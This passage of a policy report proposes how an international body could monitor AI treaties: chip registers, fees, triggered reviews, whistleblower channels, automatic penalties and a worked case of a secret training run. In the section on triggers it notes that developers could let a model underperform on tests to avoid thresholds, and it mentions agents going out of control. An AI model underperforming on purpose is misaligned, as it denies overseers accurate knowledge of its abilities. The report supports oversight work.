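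None of this hides the locations of data centres, which governments may want to keep secret after the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites. Chips that report their location might reveal only a general area, though Scher and Thiergart think these chips would first need better protection against tampering. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres built into containers, which inspectors could examine and seal before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. They also advise governments to build AI facilities well away from military equipment, which is much cheaper to arrange before construction than after.

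## A monitoring body for AI agreements, designed from the evidence

An institution has to own the instruments that can count chips and expose false logs, send inspectors, and act on the findings. The treaty bodies' failures suggest nine rules for designing one. The rules assume an agreement that limits the size of training runs and requires governments to declare their AI chips, because inspectors could check compliance with both. Deadlines and amounts without a source are illustrations.

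MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a detailed text for comparison. The treaty would create an international agency with its own inspectors. Many of its mechanisms would also suit a milder agreement.

### Secure money and fixed dates

The human rights committees lost whole sessions because they depend on a yearly budget, and two countries are responsible for 42% of it. The *Tentative Draft* would repeat this mistake by funding its agency through contributions based on a version of the UN's scale.

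An AI monitoring body should instead start with a reserve equal to a year's budget, which members pay when they join. If members responsible for 42% of its income then stopped paying, the reserve would cover the gap for more than two years. Chip operators could provide its regular income by paying a registration fee. An annual fee of $10 per chip would raise about $200 million from the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This would be trivial for operators, because an Nvidia H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025.

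A monitor funded by the industry may come to protect it. The risk is smaller if the treaty sets the fee and a company that refuses to pay loses its registration, without which it cannot legally run its chips. National parliaments could still block the payments, and any reserve would eventually run out.

Money alone would not solve the problem of governments that never report. Human rights committees almost never review them, and the committees then lose meeting time because fewer reports arrive. The AI body should therefore review every member once a year, on a date announced in advance. If a government's declaration were 30 days late, the staff would write the file themselves from chip makers' sales records, satellite images and other governments' information, and would record the missing declaration as a breach. The number of staff would depend on how many chips members have, not on how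 many reports they send.

A file compiled without the government's help will contain errors, and a false accusation would hurt the body's reputation. But an AI monitor would start with much better outside information than a human rights committee has, since public sources already link more than three-quarters of frontier chips to an owner. The government could also correct the file at any time by sending its declaration.

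### Declarations and triggers

A periodic report mostly describes laws and policies, and a part-time expert in Geneva can't tell what it leaves out. An AI body should ask for facts that an inspector can check. Under the *Tentative Draft*, governments would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, giving its location, the number and type of chips, their serial numbers and the connections between them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

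The draft also requires governments to report medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, before they start. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. An agency with a backlog like the treaty bodies' would either let unexamined runs go ahead or delay harmless ones for months. So a body should not take on the power to approve training runs until it has enough staff to review them.

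Governments will worry more about the register itself, because an enemy could use it as a list of targets. A government could partly address this by keeping the list and giving the monitor only a digital fingerprint of each entry. Inspectors would pick entries at random, and the government would reveal only those addresses. This protects only the sites that inspectors have not yet visited, and it makes omissions harder for outsiders to spot. A government that expects to be bombed may reasonably find this protection insufficient.

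Even yearly reviews would miss a lot in this industry, so certain events should also trigger a review. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a similar approach, in which a developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will put certain protections in place before proceeding. A monitoring body could, for example, open a review within two weeks when a model passes an agreed test score, when a declared site grows by a quarter, or when an AI agent causes a serious incident.

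ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a similar combination for American law. Developers would send the federal government confidential reports every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and would report material changes within four business days.

Developers run most of the tests, so they could delay one or let a model underperform. Thresholds also lead to quibbles, as Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research did. Both problems matter less if crossing a threshold leads only to a review. The threshold can then be well below the actual limit, and a false alarm takes some staff time. A developer also cannot hide a data centre's growth by letting a model underperform on a test.

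### Insiders and complaints

Human rights committees hear from civil society mainly around scheduled reviews, and people who speak to them may face reprisals. The AI body needs a year-round channel for civil society groups and for people inside companies and ministries. The *Tentative Draft* offers strong protection on paper. It would void confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, protect whistleblowers' relatives, oblige governments to offer asylum, and make retaliation a breach of the treaty. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, also recommends protecting employees who warn their government of dangers, but this would help little if the government had ordered the forbidden training run.

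Protecting sources is not enough if nobody acts on their tips. The body should have to reply to each tip within a week and say within two months whether it has opened an inquiry. Anonymous sources could read the answer in a secure mailbox. Publishing a yearly count of tips, inquiries and confirmed violations would make it harder for the body to quietly ignore tips.

American negotiators could fairly complain that such a channel for tips would expose their companies more than Chinese ones, because an engineer in California risks less by using it than an engineer in Beijing. That imbalance, which no rule can remove, is a reason to rely heavily on chip counts and power meters in every country and to treat tips as supplementary evidence. False tips from rivals are a smaller problem, because a tip would only start a check, and inspectors can quickly test a claim about a particular building.

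Complaints from victims need different treatment from tips, because the complainant wants a remedy. UN petitions take years, and the remedies are often vague. An AI body should sort complaints by urgency on the day they arrive. If a forbidden run is under way or an agent is out of control, it might decide within five days whether to inspect. For an old dispute about a safety test, it might take six months. Its remedies should state who must do what, by when, and how they must prove they did it. "Power down hall 3 by noon on Friday and let inspectors seal the switches" is much harder to evade than "strengthen oversight".

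The *Tentative Draft* already requires a government to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But only another government can start that procedure, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to persuade its own ministry to act. The company should be able to file a concern directly.

Fast decisions will sometimes be wrong. An operator whose data centre stood idle for a week would lose about $3.4 million if it had 10,000 chips that rented for $2 an hour each. Emergency orders should therefore lapse after a week unless three independent experts confirm them, and the body should compensate operators for false alarms. That cost seems tolerable if it allows the body to stop a run before it finishes.

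### Who should judge

States elect the treaty bodies' members, and AI companies pick their own evaluators. For the AI body, national academies of science could draw up a shortlist, from which its members would elect experts for a single six-year term. Nobody at the body could own shares in an AI developer or take a job with one within two years of leaving. A lottery would assign inspectors to sites.

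The *Tentative Draft* gives governments more influence over individuals. The inspected government would have to approve the inspectors, and the agency's director would need the council's support for a second four-year term. A director who wants a second term has a reason to avoid offending large members.

Strict rules on conflicts of interest could exclude most of the people who understand frontier models. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, who led Amazon's research lab for general AI, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget to develop such a model. However, checking a training log takes less expertise than building the model. Former employees could also work for the body if they stayed out of cases about their old company.

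Countries without frontier developers may be good places to recruit inspectors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that inspectors from a country with its own labs might go easy on those labs or use inspections to spy on rivals. It recommends Australia for this reason, but concedes that Beijing would hardly see an American ally as neutral.

### What happens after a finding

A government with poor grades from the Human Rights Committee faces no further consequences. Governments negotiating an AI agreement should agree on penalties before anyone knows who will break the rules. A missed declaration could bring extra inspections at the state's expense. If a government refused access, other members would stop delivering chips to the operator concerned. A confirmed run above the limit would extend that ban to the whole country until inspectors had verified the shutdown. These penalties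 should start automatically unless three-quarters of members vote to stop them, so opponents of a penalty would have to gather the votes, rather than its supporters as is usual.

The certainty of a penalty matters more here than its severity. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the violator and the monitor detects half of all violations. If a penalty of 25 always follows detection, the expected penalty is 12.5, which is enough to deter. If a penalty of 100 follows detection only 5% of the time, the expected penalty is 2.5. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other.

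The *Tentative Draft* goes much further and would let members, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb data centres where somebody was trying to build superintelligence. Other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The draft argues that states which understand the danger might attack anyway, so rules are better than none. But such a clause would make governments even less willing to reveal where their data centres are, so a body that depends on declarations should leave force out of its rules.

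Automatic penalties could also drive a powerful member out of the agreement, so the early steps should be small enough for members to accept. If a state leaves over an additional inspection, the others have probably learned something useful about its willingness to comply.

The last rule is that the body should publish a short verdict on every inspection: compliant, in breach, or unable to tell because access was refused. Secret reports deprive domestic critics of material, as they did in Russia. The technical evidence would go into a confidential annex, because publishing it could give away a model's design. Experts from several member states could read the annex in a secure room. The inspected government could ask to move a passage to the annex but could not delete the verdict.

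Anyone who reads an annex can leak it, and limiting access to a small group will not satisfy everyone who distrusts the body. Still, METR's review of Anthropic showed how little outsiders can judge when the best evidence stays with the company. If the few readers came from rival states, it would at least be hard to hide that a verdict was false.

### Hypothetical: an undeclared training run

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations. On 1 March 2029 a company in a member state starts a secret run on 4,000 H100 chips in a converted warehouse. The site is too small for satellites to recognise reliably, and the government believes the chips are in storage. If each chip works at 40% of its top speed, the site performs about 1.4 × 10²³ operations a day. The run will pass the limit on 12 May and finish on 30 June with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. On 20 March one of the company's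 engineers decides to tell somebody about the run.

Under treaty-body procedures, the engineer cannot file a petition about the run, because it did not violate her own rights. She gives her evidence to a civil society group. The committee might send the government an urgent letter, and the government would sincerely answer that it knows of no such run. The government's next periodic report, sent on time in January 2030, does not mention the warehouse. If the queue is almost four years long, as it is today, the committee reaches the report in December 2033. A staff member has spent about six weeks preparing the review, and 18 part-time experts discuss the report with officials for two days. The group's shadow report describes the warehouse, but nobody can inspect it. The committee recommends better oversight of data centres and asks for a reply within a year. By then the company has had the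 model for more than four years.

The new body would handle the same tip like this:

| Date in 2029 | What happens | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | The engineer sends the address, photographs and some serial numbers | None |
| 21 March | Analysts classify the tip as urgent and reply to her | 2 analysts |
| 23 March | Sales records show that the company bought 4,000 chips missing from the register | 3 more analysts |
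| 24 March | The director calls an inspection, and members do not vote to stop it | 1 lawyer |
| 25 March | Inspectors enter and find the chips running | 8 inspectors |
| 27 March | The company powers down the hall, and inspectors seal it | The same 8 |
| 30 March | The government explains that the company misled it | The same lawyer |
| April | Engineers repeat samples of the logged work | 4 engineers |
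| 1 May | The body publishes its verdict and files the annex | The lawyer and engineers |

When the inspectors arrive, the run has used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. The undeclared cluster is already a breach, even if the company claims that it meant to stop in time, and inspectors can prove the breach by counting. The case takes about 35 weeks of one person's work, if the analysts and inspectors each spend a week on it, the engineers four weeks and the lawyer six. That is nearly six times the work the UN office puts into preparing a country review.

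This version assumes a brave engineer and a cooperative government. If nobody had written, the body could still have noticed the missing chips by comparing sales records with the register due on 31 March. If that comparison took three weeks and getting inside took two days, inspectors would arrive on 23 April, when the run had reached 73% of the limit. That margin is uncomfortable but probably sufficient.

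If the company had bought untraceable chips before the treaty, both methods might have failed unless somebody reported the run. If the government had refused entry on 25 March, the run would have continued. The body would have announced the refusal at once, and members would have had 48 days to apply pressure before the run passed the limit. Their success would have depended almost entirely on which government it was.

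### How other proposals share power

MIRI has moved towards giving the largest powers more control. In the *Tentative Draft*, a council of 15 states approves surprise inspections by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats but no veto. The later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts with a council of two, the United States and China. According to MIRI's summary, this council decides unanimously.

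| | Earlier MIRI draft | November 2025 version | The nine rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states | The United States and China at first | All members |
| A surprise inspection goes ahead | If a majority agrees | If both governments agree | Unless three-quarters object |
| Could China or the United States alone block an inspection of itself? | No | Yes | No |

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it reflects who has the power and because fewer governments would have to agree on changes. They also expect the United States and China to keep checking each other with their own intelligence services, so each would still have some information about the other if an inspection were blocked. The other members would not have that information. Washington and Beijing seem more likely to sign this version, but it would be much less useful to everyone else.

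*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. An invented example shows how much this depends on verification. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 8 to each country and a race is worth 3. A country that races alone gets 6, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. Restraint is then the better choice for a country that is more than 60% sure the other will also hold back, and inspections can supply that confidence. But if racing alone is worth 10, because the winner expects a permanent lead, racing is the better choice however sure a country is that the other will hold back. Restraint would become the better choice only if a penalty reliably reduced the winner's gain.

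In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Such constraints fit the rule about declarations better than a ban on superintelligence does, because an auditor can examine a development process step by step, while nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins. They also demand more of auditors, who would have to work inside the companies, where they would learn little from counting chips.

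Chennery and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre, who studied past inspections, advise starting with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" and preparing an international inspectorate for later. The phrase could mean that each government oversees its own labs, or that two governments oversee each other's. Domestic oversight could start at once and would train inspectors, but a rival would have no reason to believe the results. Mutual oversight would let each government verify the other's compliance, but Washington would have to let Chinese officials into American labs. A sensible order might be domestic oversight using shared methods, then joint trials, then mutual visits.

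MIRI also expects a gradual path. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then open secure channels and tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. The channel they announced in September 2026 matches part of the second stage.

A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization with authority to monitor compliance as well as set standards and share technology. China has since founded an organisation of that name but has not announced any such authority for it.

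### Refusal, ratification and states without a voice

The two largest AI powers may refuse to join. The United States has rejected global governance of AI, and Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring China to a mutual agreement. That threat might work on China, but it gives the United States no reason to join.

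A Hoover Institution paper doubts that governments could sustain restraint even if they agreed on it. It cites the difficulty of verification, national self-interest, and the benefits of AI, which make long restrictions unpopular. Voters would be giving up new medicines, for example, to prevent a disaster that might never come. MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until a crisis suddenly creates it. That is true of some treaties, but nobody records the ones for which the crisis never came, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. The best argument for designing a monitoring body now is the more modest one that governments will have little time to do so after a crisis.

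Inspection powers might also deter states that would join a weaker agreement. The human rights treaties suggest this, since many governments that ratified them have not accepted the petition procedure. But the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties even though it allows challenge inspections. Perhaps states joined because they expected nobody to request one, or because they thought the promise of trade in chemicals was worth the intrusion.

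An AI agreement could offer a similar bargain. Under the *Tentative Draft*, members could normally buy AI chips from one another and would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. The number of members should also matter less to negotiators than it did in the human rights system, because ten parties with most of the world's chips would achieve more than 150 parties with none.

Putting inspections in an optional protocol would probably fail, because states with something to hide would accept the reporting duties and decline the inspectors. Declarations and counting belong in the main treaty. More sensitive measures, such as permanent meters inside data centres, could start later or apply only to the largest sites.

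The third danger is that poor countries would have to follow rules written by rich ones. The threshold of 16 H100 chips is about what a well-funded university lab has, so a university in Kenya might have to register its machines and accept inspectors. In MIRI's later version, Kenya would at first have no seat on the council that writes the rules. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is similarly unequal, and India called it discriminatory, refused to join, and built a bomb.

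ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, asks for a funded seat for developing countries in global AI governance. Income from the chip fee could pay for travel and technical advisers, and universities could send a one-page declaration instead of a full register. States without large data centres should also have votes on the council and a right to appeal against findings. To prevent delay, an appeal could suspend penalties but not inspections. These measures would not make power equal, because the countries with the chips can still leave, and the body would then lose most of its purpose.

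### What could start without the United States and China

The 21 countries that called for control of frontier AI could adopt most of the nine rules among themselves.

| Rule | Could a coalition adopt it alone? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for several years | Yes | Far fewer chips to charge fees on |
| Reviews without a report | Yes | Only public sources for non-members |
| Declarations to be checked | Yes, on members' territory | No access to American or Chinese sites |
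| Reviews after triggers | Partly | Depends on developers that want to sell in member states |
| Protected channel | Yes | Little protection for sources outside the coalition |
| Urgent complaints and precise remedies | Yes, for members | Non-members can ignore the orders |
| Independent experts | Yes | Many of the best-informed people work in the two absent countries |
| Consequences agreed in advance | Partly | Costly to use against large trading partners |
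| Public findings with an annex | Yes | Little to put in the annex on foreign runs |

Such a coalition could inspect American companies' data centres in Europe or Australia and make independent testing a condition of selling a model to its citizens. But it could not verify that nobody had exceeded a training limit in Texas or Guizhou. That limit is the most important commitment, and the coalition could only prepare for monitoring it.

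The coalition has more leverage than its lack of frontier labs suggests. The Netherlands is among the signatories that Stanciuc lists, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that TSMC uses to produce most AI chips. The Dutch government could in theory make exports of these machines conditional on inspections, but ASML needs American components, and Washington would hardly let a small ally use them against the United States. The coalition could more easily use market access to apply pressure.

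The rehearsal may still be worth the money. The Lowy Institute wants Australia to fund research on verification and to invite operators to test instruments in working data centres. Australia has 160 such centres, with 90 more in development. The institute also recalls that in 1996, when a single state could block the nuclear test-ban treaty in the negotiations, Australia rescued it by taking the draft directly to the UN General Assembly. The treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring network works, and Australia hosts 21 of the network's facilities.
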